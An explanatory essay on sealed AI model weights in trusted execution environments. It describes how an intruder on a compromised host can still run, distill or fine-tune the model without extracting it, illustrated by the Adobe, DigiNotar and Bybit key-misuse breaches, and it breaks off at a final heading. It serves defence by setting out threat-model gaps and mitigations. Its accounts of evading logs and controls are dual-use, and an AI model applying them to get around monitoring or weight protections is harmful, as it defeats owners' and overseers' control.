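# Using sealed AI model weights through a compromised host, without extracting them

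## What sealing protects, and what a compromised host can still do

Sealed weights are the learned numbers of an AI model, decrypted only inside protected hardware. The hardware runs the model on request and returns the answers, but nobody can copy the weights out, not even the host machine's administrator. The idea comes from cryptography, where banks and software companies have long kept their keys in tamper-resistant boxes. As with those boxes, an intruder who breaks into the computer that sends requests to the hardware can send requests too, and will usually get replies. How much the intruder gains without extracting the model depends largely on controls outside the protected hardware.

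A language model processes its input by multiplying it by numbers called weights, which are set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The weights hold most of what a developer pays for in training, and they fit in a file. Anyone who copies that file can run the model anywhere and for any purpose, and the owner can't monitor its use or take the copy back. The only safeguards that remain in the copy are those trained into the model, and further training can weaken them.

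The simplest defence is to keep the model on the vendor's own servers and let customers reach it over the internet. But many customers would rather not send patient records or trade secrets to somebody else's servers, so NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, promotes shipping encrypted weights to the customer's own data centre. The model then runs on a machine the vendor does not control, and the biggest risk for the model provider is that the infrastructure's owner steals the weights, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Dell and SpaceXAI already use the company's chips to protect proprietary weights on business premises. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should work on, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts.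 Confidential computing, as this kind of protection is known, came fourth in importance. A secure weight module, a proposed device that would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant boundary, came eighth.

### Keys that never leave the box

The older device is the hardware security module, or HSM. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and also "provides cryptographic processing". It creates a key, uses the key when a connected computer sends a request, and never releases it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs its key service this way. AWS generates the keys in HSMs, the keys work only there, and customers cannot export them in plaintext. A software company with such a key sends the HSM a program, or a short digest of one, and gets back a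 digital signature that customers' computers will accept.

Möller (2025) points out in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* that if an HSM signs on demand, an attacker who controls its host can sign anything, and "the HSM only prevents key extraction". In 2012, intruders at Adobe got malware signed with a key that never left its hardware.

An intruder does not have to stay on the host to keep using a key held in an HSM. *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, describes how the passwords and access tokens for HSMs are commonly left in files and environment variables on the host. Anyone who copies them can use the key later from another machine, as long as that machine has a network route to the HSM. The logs don't help much, because an HSM has no information about which program is calling it or why.

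Some devices can limit how a compromised host uses them. Certain HSMs run their owner's code, which, according to Unmitigated Risk, can require approval by a quorum of people, restrict use to permitted hours, and cap the rate of requests. Möller built a prototype on the TKey, a small USB security device, that signs a message only if the host also supplies proof that the message already appears in a public log. An intruder on the host may still be able to get signatures, but not in secret. Each signature takes about 15 seconds, which incidentally limits the intruder to fewer than 6,000 a day.

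### One request, start to finish

The TKey has 128 KiB of working memory. A trillion weights at one byte each need more than seven million times that, so a large model cannot fit on such a device. Designers instead use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of an ordinary processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE. The hardware blocks access to its memory, even for the operating system. Debugging tools do not work inside it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running. Engineers often call the program and its protected area an enclave. For AI work, the protection must also cover the graphics chips, because they do the multiplying.

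A hospital might want to run a vendor's model on servers in its basement. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the vendor first encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The file is useless without the key, so the storage needs less protection than the enclave. The hospital's host then starts the enclave, which runs a generic loader that contains no secrets and whose code every party can inspect. The enclave has no direct connection to the outside world, and everything it sends or receives passes through a single predefined tunnel to the host.

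Through that tunnel comes the encrypted file. The decryption key sits elsewhere, in a key management service, and getting it takes four steps:

1. The key service holds the key that will decrypt the weights.
2. The enclave opens an encrypted channel to the service, with the host relaying the traffic.
3. The enclave sends its attestation, which includes a temporary public key that it has just created.
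4. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key, and sends it back.

Only the enclave can decrypt the reply. The host carried every message but learned nothing it could use to decrypt the weights. The host also cannot reuse an old attestation, because in the version NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes, the verifier supplies a new random number each time and rejects stale evidence. The enclave then decrypts the weights in its protected memory and loads the model.

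When a doctor types a question, it travels to the host, then through the tunnel into the enclave, where the model runs. The answer returns the same way. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". It adds no delay to individual requests because it plays no part in them. Attestation established which program would receive the key, but not who would be asking the questions.

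Encrypting the questions does not close that gap. In the simpler of two arrangements that Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow, the service provider decrypts each prompt and passes it to the enclave, so an intruder on the host could read the doctors' questions as well as add new ones. In the stricter, end-to-end arrangement, the client takes a public key from the enclave's attestation and encrypts the doctor's prompt so that only the enclave, not the host, can read it. But any program can take the same public key and encrypt its own prompt, and the white paper's design includes no check on who the client is.

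### Reading, commanding and changing

An attacker could have three distinct powers over a secret. Reading it means obtaining the weights or the key itself. Commanding it means making the hardware use it on an input the attacker chooses. Changing it means altering what the hardware will do from then on.

Sealing stops an intruder on the host from reading the weights, but the intruder can still send the model commands, because the hospital needs a model that answers requests. Sealing only partly prevents the intruder from changing the weights. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets two goals, that the host be unable to read code and data in the protected machine and unable to alter them. Data on its way to the graphics chip carries a cryptographic tag, and if anyone has modified the data, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. An intruder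 therefore cannot overwrite the weights directly. But if the hardware accepts a command to train the model further, the intruder can change the weights by sending that command, and the tag will still match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave such further training, usually called fine-tuning, outside the scope of their design.

Access rules often reflect the same separation. AWS lets customers decide who may manage a key and who may use it, but neither group can export it.

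An attacker who can only issue commands can still obtain secret data if a command returns it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a case in which the vendor keeps the decryption key in a cloud provider's key service and an attacker takes over the vendor's administrator account there. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits one policy to grant itself permission to decrypt, and has the service decrypt them. It then has the weights without ever having seen the key. By their account, this is why the RAND research organisation's report on weight security requires a key generated and stored inside the TEE for the two highest of its five protection levels. They also advise logging each use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until the enclave needs it. These measures protect the decrypt command but don't affect prompts once the model has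 loaded.

A request for an answer returns far less than a request to decrypt, but it still gives an attacker something. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory survey of models on drones, medical sensors and other small devices, distinguishes between copying a locked model, recovering working weights, and repeatedly querying the device. A lock that makes the copy unusable can leave the other two routes open. The survey also treats the ability to send inputs and control of the surrounding software as separate attacker profiles, and a compromised host gives an attacker both capabilities.

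### What the threat models leave to others

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker with complete control over every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE. The intruder on the hospital's host fits this description. Their several-page list of risks includes flaws in the enclave or the graphics chip, tampered components from suppliers, broken cryptography, careless key policies and a poisoned build environment. Nearly every entry involves weights, keys or user data leaking out, or malicious code getting in to leak them. No entry covers an intruder who sends prompts to the model without trying to break the seal.

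The closest entry in the catalogue is a warning about overly permissive access to and from the enclave, and its example is a list of outside services that the enclave may contact. Earlier, the document's requirements for a confidential model include defences against attempts to extract the weights and architecture "from the deployed model". That could cover theft through carefully chosen queries, but the catalogue doesn't address it. The white paper says it is not a comprehensive security review, and its subject is confidentiality, so the omission is not a serious error. Still, a buyer would be wrong to assume that the design protects against misuse.

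NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is more explicit about its limits. Its guarantee is that people with privileged access to the infrastructure will not see weights, keys or decrypted memory through normal control of the platform. It excludes a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the protected machine, applications that log their users' data, and a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. It also excludes side channels, physical attack and denial of service. Stolen access to the model is neither covered by the guarantee nor listed as an exclusion. A table of responsibilities addresses it by assigning authorization to whoever develops the application or the gateway in front of the model, while the customer decides which callers to approve.

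NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes a protected machine that offers a narrow web endpoint to "approved callers", normally behind a gateway. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* accepts inbound traffic from the "approved gateway". These rules are a sensible defense against strangers on the network, but they don't stop someone who has taken over the gateway, because that person's prompts arrive from the approved address.

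The vendor would have difficulty noticing the misuse. Under NVIDIA's arrangement, the model provider sees neither inputs nor outputs, which gives the hospital the privacy it wanted, and one selling point is less dependence on metered access. The vendor might have noticed an unusual run of prompts on its own servers, but here only the hospital can look for one, and the intruder may control the machine that handles the prompts.

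Academic designs differ on whether to consider this attacker. *SpliTEE* (2026), a scheme for splitting a model between a TEE and an unprotected graphics chip, declares model stealing through prompts and answers out of scope. *Amulet* (2025), which protects models on users' own devices, assumes an adversary who can send the model any number of queries of any kind, which is more realistic for a compromised host. But its stated aim is to keep the original model from the user, and the model's answers can be valuable even if the model stays hidden.

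Physical tampering and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use, can break the seal itself and are a separate subject.

### What decides an intruder's gain

An intruder can use the model in three main ways without breaking the seal. The first is inference, which means running the model for the intruder's own purposes, at someone else's expense and perhaps without the checks a public service would apply. The second is distillation, which means training another model on the sealed model's answers so that it gains some of the same abilities. The third is fine-tuning, which changes the sealed model itself. Once the hospital has removed the intruder, the inference stops, though the intruder keeps any information the answers contained. A distilled model still works elsewhere, and the hospital's doctors still get answers from the altered model if the intruder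 fine-tuned it.

Which of these an intruder can do, and to what extent, depends first on which commands the hardware accepts. An enclave that only runs inference offers no direct way to retrain the model. It also depends on what each reply contains. A plain-text reply reveals the tokens the model chose, which are the units of text, about four characters long, that models read and write. Some interfaces also return logits, the model's scores for every token it might have chosen, which give someone trying to copy the model much more information per request.

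The volume of output an intruder can collect is roughly the rate of answers multiplied by dwell time, the period before someone removes the intruder. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, a day yields 86 million tokens and a month about 2.6 billion. Sealing barely slows the hospital or an intruder on its host. When NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its Blackwell Ultra chips, protection reduced throughput by between 1 and 7.5 percent, depending on the load. An intruder who used a lot of capacity would compete with the staff and might be noticed because of the slowdown, while one who took a small share could continue for months. Oesch and colleagues argue that any meaningful security claim should state the attacker's budget, including the number of queries and the time available. The claim that the host cannot read sealed weights is therefore incomplete without those figures.

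The remaining factor is who can authorize a request. If the host can do so alone, an intruder who controls it can issue every command the hardware accepts, at full speed, for as long as they keep control. If approval has to come from somewhere the intruder does not control, such as a second machine or a person holding a separate key, compromising the host is not enough to issue those commands.

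## Adobe, 2012: malware signed with a key that never left its hardware

On 27 September 2012, Adobe announced that two hacking tools carried valid Adobe digital signatures. Adobe kept its signing keys in HSMs inside physically secure buildings, and its investigators concluded that nobody had extracted the key. The intruders had instead taken over a computer authorized to request signatures and used it to request at least three.

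### What a signature makes people believe

A code signature links a program to a named company. *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a 2018 white paper by Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues at NIST and the US National Security Agency, describes how this usually works. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and sends the public one to a certification authority, which confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate tying its name to the public key. The signer then uses the private key to sign each program it releases, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A successful check shows that nobody has altered the program since it was signed, and that whoever signed it was able to use that company's private key.

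None of this shows that the program is harmless, but computers and people often act as if it did. Some systems will install or launch only programs with valid signatures, and signed malware gets past them, as Kim, Kwon and Dumitras point out in *Certified Malware*. It can also get past antivirus programs, which often don't scan signed files. A user who is unsure about a download may well go ahead with it after seeing Adobe's name.

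### From a foothold to three signed files

Esler (2012), *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, quotes at length Adobe's statement of what its investigators believed had happened. The intruders first compromised one Adobe machine, then moved from it to a build server, a computer that turns source code into finished programs. Adobe did not identify the first machine or say how the intruders got in, and Threatpost complained in *What's the Meaning of This* that these missing details were the most important ones. Because finished programs need signatures, the build server could send files to Adobe's code-signing service, which could use the keys in the HSMs. The intruders sent their own files by the same protocol that Adobe used for its real software, and the service returned them signed.

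Aitel (2012), in *Code signing FTW!*, remarked that the attackers knew enough about Adobe to find and use its custom signing interface. But they did not have to attack the cryptography or the HSM.

Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) gives the times of the three signatures to the second. The intruders had myGeeksmail.dll signed at 8:48 p.m. Pacific time on 25 July, libeay32.dll at 8:44 p.m. the next day, and PwDump7.exe 27 seconds later. PwDump7.exe extracts password hashes, the scrambled form in which Windows stores passwords, and relies on libeay32.dll, an ordinary encryption library. myGeeksmail.dll was an add-on for Microsoft's web server software, and Silicon UK reported that it could intercept and change the traffic passing through a server.

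PwDump7 was already circulating unsigned, so the intruders gained only Adobe's name by signing it. A reader commenting on Esler's post guessed that they wanted to run the signed copy on a server that allows only programs from trusted companies. Adobe thought attackers use such tools in highly targeted operations, to spread through a network they have already entered.

Reports differ on when the intruders reached the build server. An Adobe spokesperson said late July, according to Computerwoche's *Hackers compromise Adobe server, use it to digitally sign malicious files*, while Dark Reading's *Adobe Says Its Code Signing Infrastructure Has Been Hacked* gives early July. The spokesperson was closer to the investigation but gave a provisional finding, and the signature times fit either date. The intruders got their first signature within days if they arrived in late July, but may have spent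 two or three weeks on the server first if they arrived in early July.

### Checking the requester and checking the request

Adobe admitted straight away that the build server's configuration did not meet the company's own standard for such machines, and that its process for granting access to the signing service had failed to catch this. A properly configured server might have kept the intruders out, but it would not have changed what they could do once they were in.

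Adobe had otherwise limited the server quite carefully. It could request signatures but couldn't use the certificate system's other functions. The account it used to fetch source code could reach only one product, which was not Flash Player or Reader. Adobe reviewed every change to that product's code and found none made by the server's account. The permission to request signatures seems to have had no comparable limit, because the service signed three files that weren't part of any Adobe product.

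The service evidently checked which machine had sent a request, but not whether the file was Adobe's. This is an inference, because Adobe never published the service's internal rules, but the signed password stealer is hard to explain otherwise. The intruders sent their requests from an authorized build server, so even a flawless check of the sender would have let them through.

An HSM that receives only a digest cannot check what the program does, because the digest doesn't contain that information. A person or another system has to examine the file before the request reaches the HSM, somewhere the intruder does not control.

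To do this, Cooper and colleagues recommend that an organization keep a list of who may submit code and for which projects, consider requiring two people to approve each signature, and review code before signing it. In their example for firmware, a device's built-in software, approvers examine the code and submit it with their approval, and the signing system inspects the whole package before using the production key. The project list would give little protection by itself, since an intruder can label a file as anything. It helps if someone also compares the file with what the project was supposed to produce. The white paper treats checking the submitter's identity and authority as a standard part of the signer's job, but says only that the signer "may also take additional steps" to check the code. Adobe's service was therefore not unusual in checking only the submitter.

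Adobe's interim signing service had a stricter check. The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) and SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware* both report that it included "offline human verification" that every file was valid Adobe software. Computerwoche also reports that people checked files by hand before the service signed them. CRN's *Adobe Signing Certificates Commandeered For Malicious Utilities* instead says that the check made sure the signatures were valid, which would be a much weaker test. The malware's signatures had also been valid, so the other three accounts are more plausible. However, all four rely on Adobe's own announcement, and Adobe did not explain how its reviewers decided that a file was genuine.

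Stricter identity checks would not have been a substitute, as a more recent case shows. Microsoft's Artifact Signing service issues short-lived signing certificates to customers who pass a detailed identity check. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), a criminal group passed that check, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities, and sold signatures to other criminals, who uploaded malware and got back files signed under certificates valid for 72 hours. One customer signed a fake Microsoft Teams installer and bought advertisements to lead people to it, and some of the victims ended up with ransomware. Microsoft disrupted the group in May 2026, after about a year of operation, and has revoked more than a thousand of its certificates. The group didn't break into a host, but the $5,000 to $9,000 its customers paid gives an idea of what it is worth to use a trusted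 key without possessing it.

The second check is harder to design for a sealed model. Adobe could in principle compare any file with its records of what it had built. A hospital has no record of the questions its doctors ought to ask, and an intruder's prompt may be identical to one a doctor would type. A software company can have someone look at each release, but people couldn't review prompts by hand as fast as a busy model receives them.

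### What the HSM achieved

Adobe shut down its signing infrastructure as soon as it had verified the signatures on the malware, within minutes according to The Next Web. The intruders could then get no more signatures, because they had no copy of the key. If they had copied it, they could have kept signing files on their own computers, and Adobe's only remedy would have been to revoke the certificate. Adobe revoked it only on 4 October, a week after its announcement. Even then, computers that didn't check for revocations would have kept accepting new malware signed with the copied key.

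The HSM therefore let Adobe stop the theft of signatures, but it did not help Adobe detect it. Adobe learned of the misuse when it received samples of the malware, on a date it has not disclosed. The public announcement came nine weeks after the first known signature. The intruders may have had access for only part of that time, but nothing in Adobe's account suggests a limit on how many files they could have had signed while they had it.

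The attackers seem to have used the access sparingly. *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012), a post by the security company F-Secure, lists three files. F-Secure had found none of the signed copies among its customers and agreed with Adobe that they came from a single source. The day before, The Next Web had updated a widely read article to say that F-Secure had counted over 5,000 pieces of malware signed with the certificate, but F-Secure's post contains no such figure. The 5,000 may have been a count of everything signed with the certificate, most of it Adobe's legitimate software, but either way it should not be treated as a count of malware.

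Threatpost's *Malware Signed by Adobe Certificate Only Used in Limited Targeted Attacks* reported that Microsoft's researchers also found that the signed tools were not prevalent and that attackers were using them only in highly targeted attacks. Such data can't rule out signed files that nobody has found. An analyst at the antivirus company Bitdefender told Computerwoche that one could not be sure the intruders had signed only the samples Adobe shared. A complete log of signing requests, kept where the intruders could not edit it, might have shown whether they had signed others, but Adobe did not say whether it had one.

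### Taking the signatures back

Shutting down the service left the already signed files trusted, so Adobe had to revoke the certificate. This meant having the authority that issued it publish a notice that computers should no longer trust it. Revoking it outright would have invalidated everything Adobe had signed with it since December 2010. But signatures often carry a timestamp from an independent authority, so a company can revoke a certificate from a chosen date and leave earlier timestamped signatures valid. Adobe chose 10 July 2012, 15 days before the first malicious signature it knew of.

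An earlier revocation date catches more undiscovered malware but also invalidates more of the company's real products. According to *Code Signing*, a summary of research on revocation, companies rarely know exactly when the compromise began. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) showed that dates set too late had left signed malware valid after the certificate's revocation. Adobe's margin covered the three known files, and also most of July if the intruders had arrived early.

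Revoking the certificate meant that Adobe had to re-sign every legitimate Windows program it had signed with it since 10 July, along with three applications that ran on both Windows and Macintosh. The security company Tenable wrote a scanner to find affected installations, and its *Adobe Software Signed By Revoked Certificate (APSA12-01)* (2012) lists 20 products to look for, including Photoshop, Illustrator, Reader and Flash Player. Adobe issued updates signed with a new certificate and told most customers that they would notice nothing.

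Adobe told SecurityWeek that it was waiting until 4 October to revoke the certificate to give administrators of large networks time to prepare. But many of them turn off automatic updates so that they can test new versions first, and Ray P (2012), in *Adobe certificate server hacked*, complained that anyone in that position had a week to replace everything. *Code Signing* puts the average time between discovering a compromised certificate and revoking it at 171 days, so Adobe's delay was short by the standards of the field.

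Revocation also has a limited effect, because it only withdraws the company's endorsement, which matters only on computers that check for it. When Adobe tested marking the certificate as untrusted in Windows, the malicious tools still ran. Adobe instead advised administrators to block the tools with a separate Windows policy, which they could do by listing each file's digest.

Adobe could still limit the damage afterwards by revoking its certificate. A signature is useful to an attacker only while other people's computers accept it, and they can start rejecting it months after the attacker obtained it. An AI model's answers don't depend on anyone else's acceptance. If an intruder has used a hospital's sealed model to write working attack code, the code will run just as well after the vendor finds out, and the vendor has no revocation list to put it on. An attacker can also use the answers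 to train another model (distillation), whereas a signature reveals nothing usable about its key. The owner of a sealed model therefore has to set its limits before the answers go out.

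## DigiNotar and Bybit: activation cards and multiple signers as safeguards

Intruders got the signatures they wanted from DigiNotar in 2011 and Bybit in February 2025, apparently without stealing any keys. Both companies had a safeguard that could be expected to stop a compromised host from misusing a key. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, had physical cards that its hardware required before it would use a key. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several people to approve each use.

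### A card that switched the key on

Browsers relied on DigiNotar to confirm that a site using the name google.com belonged to Google, so anyone who could get certificates from DigiNotar could impersonate almost any site. DigiNotar kept its main signing keys in a networked HSM, in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a pair of interlocking doors. Eight servers ran the software that sent certificates to the HSM for signing. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the final findings of Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in.

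The intruder entered on 17 June 2011 through two public web servers with outdated software, and reached the certificate servers on 1 July by tunnelling through other machines. The hand scanner did not stop someone coming in over the network. Prins reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (2011), Fox-IT's interim account, that all eight servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password opened them all, and that the password was weak. The intruder seems to have spent the next nine days learning how the certificate software worked. On 10 July the intruder issued a rogue certificate for Google's sites, then 282 more the same day. By 20 July there were at least 531, of which 446 came from one server and 85 from another. They carried names such as Skype, Facebook and the CIA.

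An attacker who controlled a server also needed an active key to produce certificates, because the HSM would not sign without one. To activate a key, an authorized employee put a smartcard into the HSM and entered a PIN. The certificate software could then request and get signatures automatically, without the employee approving each certificate. Anyone who controlled the server while the key was active could therefore use it.

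DigiNotar had no records of when employees had used the activation cards, apart from one card that it said had been in a vault. Fox-IT found indirect evidence in the company's revocation lists. A certificate authority regularly publishes a list of certificates it has withdrawn, signed with its own key. The logs of six of the eight servers showed the software producing such lists automatically, which it could not have done with inactive keys. Fox-IT concluded that some of the keys had been active all the time. Keys left active to sign these routine lists were also available to the intruder.

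The card in the vault belonged to the authority that issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had also taken over that authority's server and installed a password-cracking tool on it. But Fox-IT found no sign that the authority's key had been active, and this was the only one of DigiNotar's authorities that the investigators felt able to clear. The finding rests partly on DigiNotar's word about the vault. If the finding is right, withholding the card protected the key even though the intruder controlled the server. That protection lasts only until someone needs the key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that an intruder could have told a server to issue certificates as soon as an employee activated its key for a legitimate purpose.

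Loading a sealed model is much like inserting the card, because attestation happens only at startup. If loading also required a card or a second administrator, an intruder could not start the model alone but could still use it whenever the hospital had it running.

DigiNotar required two people to approve each customer's certificate request. The company's database then marked the request as approved, and an employee at a workstation in a separate room passed it to the certificate servers. But the HSM did not check for proof of that approval, so the intruder could skip the procedure and send requests from the servers. Adobe's signing service had a similar gap. To close it, each request must reach the protected hardware with an approval that the host cannot forge and that is valid only for that request. For example, an approver could sign a digest of the certificate with a key kept on another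 machine, and the HSM could check that signature before adding its own.

### Logs on the servers they described

DigiNotar discovered the rogue certificates on 19 July, when a routine automatic test started working again after a failure. The test compared the certificates the servers had issued with back-office records, and some certificates had no matching record. Staff revoked those, found and revoked more over the following eight days, and by the end of July believed they had contained the incident.

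They had missed at least one certificate, issued for Google. The intruder had deleted records from the servers, and the certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted database file that Fox-IT later recovered. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from his Chrome browser, which ran extra checks on Google's certificates. For more than three weeks, someone had been using the certificate to pose as Google and probably to read people's email. DigiNotar had received requests to check it from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95 percent of them in Iran (Prins's interim figure was over 99 percent). Because the certificate did not appear in DigiNotar's own software, staff could revoke it only by creating another with the same serial number.

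The logs could not show how many more rogue certificates there were, because the logging program ran on the certificate servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights. Suspicious entries could suggest what had happened, but their absence proved nothing. On one server, logging stopped for about six and a half hours during the night after the first rogue certificates. The surviving entries gave only a certificate's name, not the serial number that staff needed to revoke it. Fox-IT could not find 198 of the logged certificates and could not match 236 serial numbers to any certificate, though software errors may explain some of the unmatched numbers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how a careful intruder might have avoided leaving even these traces by backing up the database and logs, issuing several certificates, and then restoring the backup.

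The certificate software signed its log entries in blocks so that later edits could be detected. Prins noted in the interim report that the logs on the server for Dutch government certificates had passed this check, unlike those on other servers. The final report found that logging on that server had been off for eight hours on 2 July, presumably because the intruder had stopped it. The check could not detect this gap, because signatures show only whether recorded entries have been changed.

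The HSM's own log could have been far more useful, because every signature had to pass through the HSM. This was true even if the intruder had bypassed DigiNotar's software and sent requests to the device directly, a possibility Fox-IT left open. But the HSM stored its log only briefly and lost it whenever it was switched off. The manufacturer recommended sending the log to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so. By the time Fox-IT arrived, it could not recover anything useful from the log.

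Unlike Adobe, DigiNotar could not limit its revocation to what was signed after a chosen date, because the intruder might have issued backdated certificates that looked the same as genuine ones. All the certificates from the affected authorities became suspect, including those DigiNotar had issued properly before the break-in. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

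Fox-IT advised such companies to separate logging from other vital systems, if necessary behind a gateway that lets data through in only one direction. The host can then add entries but not edit them. The protected hardware should also generate the entries, since a compromised host could fail to report its own requests. If the hardware numbers and signs each entry, a missing one leaves a visible gap. The numbering has to survive a restart, or an intruder could repeat the backup trick with the counter.

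### Three approvals through one web page

On 21 February 2025 Bybit set out to move the cryptocurrency ether out of a cold wallet, whose keys are kept offline. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes such transfers as routine. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that acted only on requests with three valid signatures. The signers used hardware devices that, like an HSM, sign without releasing the key. An attacker would apparently have to deceive or rob three people. Trail of Bits, a security company, assumed in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), its analysis from the day of the theft, that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices.

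They had instead altered a web page that all the signers used. The page belonged to Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to prepare and approve transfers. *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Safe's finding that the attackers broke into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, after the developer had downloaded a malicious project. They then hijacked the developer's temporary credentials for Safe's Amazon cloud account, which got them past its multi-factor login. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that on 19 February the attackers replaced one of the page's code files with a version set to act on Bybit's next transaction.

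Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the new code did. The page behaved normally for everyone else. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transfer from the cold wallet, four things happened:

1. The code saved a copy of the genuine transfer.
2. It replaced the transfer with a different request and sent that to the signer's wallet for approval.
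3. The signer approved, which produced a valid signature on the substituted request.
4. The code put the genuine transfer back, attached the new signature to it, and passed both on for the remaining signers.

Rivas and colleagues inferred from the code that each signer probably saw the intended transfer on the web page, since they had no recording of anyone's screen. Safe's server accepted signatures that did not match the transfers they came with. An automatic check could have caught the mismatch, and Safe has since added one.

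The substituted request changed how the wallet would behave from then on, although the signers thought they were authorizing a single payment. The crucial change was to a field called the operation type, which went from 0 to 1. A 1 makes the wallet run another program's code as though it were the wallet's own, instead of making an ordinary call to that program. The attackers' code replaced the address where the wallet looks up its instructions with the address of a program they had written. The request itself moved no money, but afterward the attackers could empty the wallet without any more signatures from Bybit.

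Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, learned of the theft half an hour after he logged on to approve the transfer, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025). The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at approximately $1.5 billion. Rivas and colleagues put it at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. In a statement about its lawsuit against North Korea, Bybit (2026) reported recovering about $48.4 million and said exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million. The two amounts total about 5 percent of the loss.

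### What the devices showed

A signer could have noticed the substitution on the hardware device's own screen, which the web page cannot alter. Some devices show only a digest, a string of characters that means nothing to a reader, and engineers call approving it blind signing. Others list the request's fields by name. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and substituted requests in this fuller format and found them easy to confuse, because the contents were mostly long strings of hexadecimal digits. A signer who noticed the 1 might still have approved the request, since Bybit had knowingly signed one of that type in January.

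They do not show which format Bybit's signers saw. Zhou signed last, on a Ledger device, and admitted that he had not fully checked the transaction there, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes a similar account of all the signers. In a proper check, as described in Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), the signer compares the request with the intended action on one computer, confirms that the request's digest matches the one on the device, and then repeats the comparison on a second computer. This takes several minutes per transaction, and Trail of Bits thinks that few people, if any, do it routinely.

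The article's proposed remedy is a standard file that tells the device how to translate each kind of request into ordinary language. A signer would then read something like "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC" instead of the raw numbers. If the web page substituted a different request, the words on the device would change. The signer does have to trust whoever wrote the file, and Ledger's staff review each one for misleading terms. An approver therefore needs both a display that the host cannot alter and a description they can understand.

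Rivas and colleagues also suggest simplifying the wallet itself. If it had accepted only transfers, the attackers would have had no operation type to change. An inference-only enclave has the same advantage.

### Why the second and third signers added little

A quorum works well against one dishonest employee or one stolen device, but its strength depends on the approvers failing independently. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-hundred chance of deceiving each of three signers. If those chances are independent, the attacker deceives all three one time in a million. If all three rely on the same web page, so that altering it deceives them all, the chance is about one in a hundred, and a fourth or fifth signer would hardly reduce it. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* likewise concludes that wallets with several signers are not secure if attackers can deceive the signers.

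Bybit's signers had separate keys and devices, but they all relied on the same source to see what the transaction contained. For a quorum to be useful, at least one approver should check the request on a different machine, with software from a different supplier. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that tests each transaction against fixed rules. Such a service could have rejected any request with an operation type of 1 unless someone had arranged an exception.

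According to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), security experts have supervised the whole approval process since the heist, and the exchange has adopted more HSM protection and multi-party computation, in which several machines use a key jointly so that none of them holds all of it. These two measures mainly make keys harder to steal, but nobody had stolen Bybit's keys. The supervision addresses the problem more directly, provided that the experts don't look at the request through the same page as the signers.

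Investigators reconstructed the Bybit attack partly through luck. The attackers tried to erase their traces, The Hacker News reports. But evidence remained on the signers' computers, and the Wayback Archive, a public collection of saved web pages, happened to have a copy of the malicious code that the attackers could not edit. At DigiNotar, the intruder could edit nearly every record that mattered.

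### Rare acts and millions of prompts

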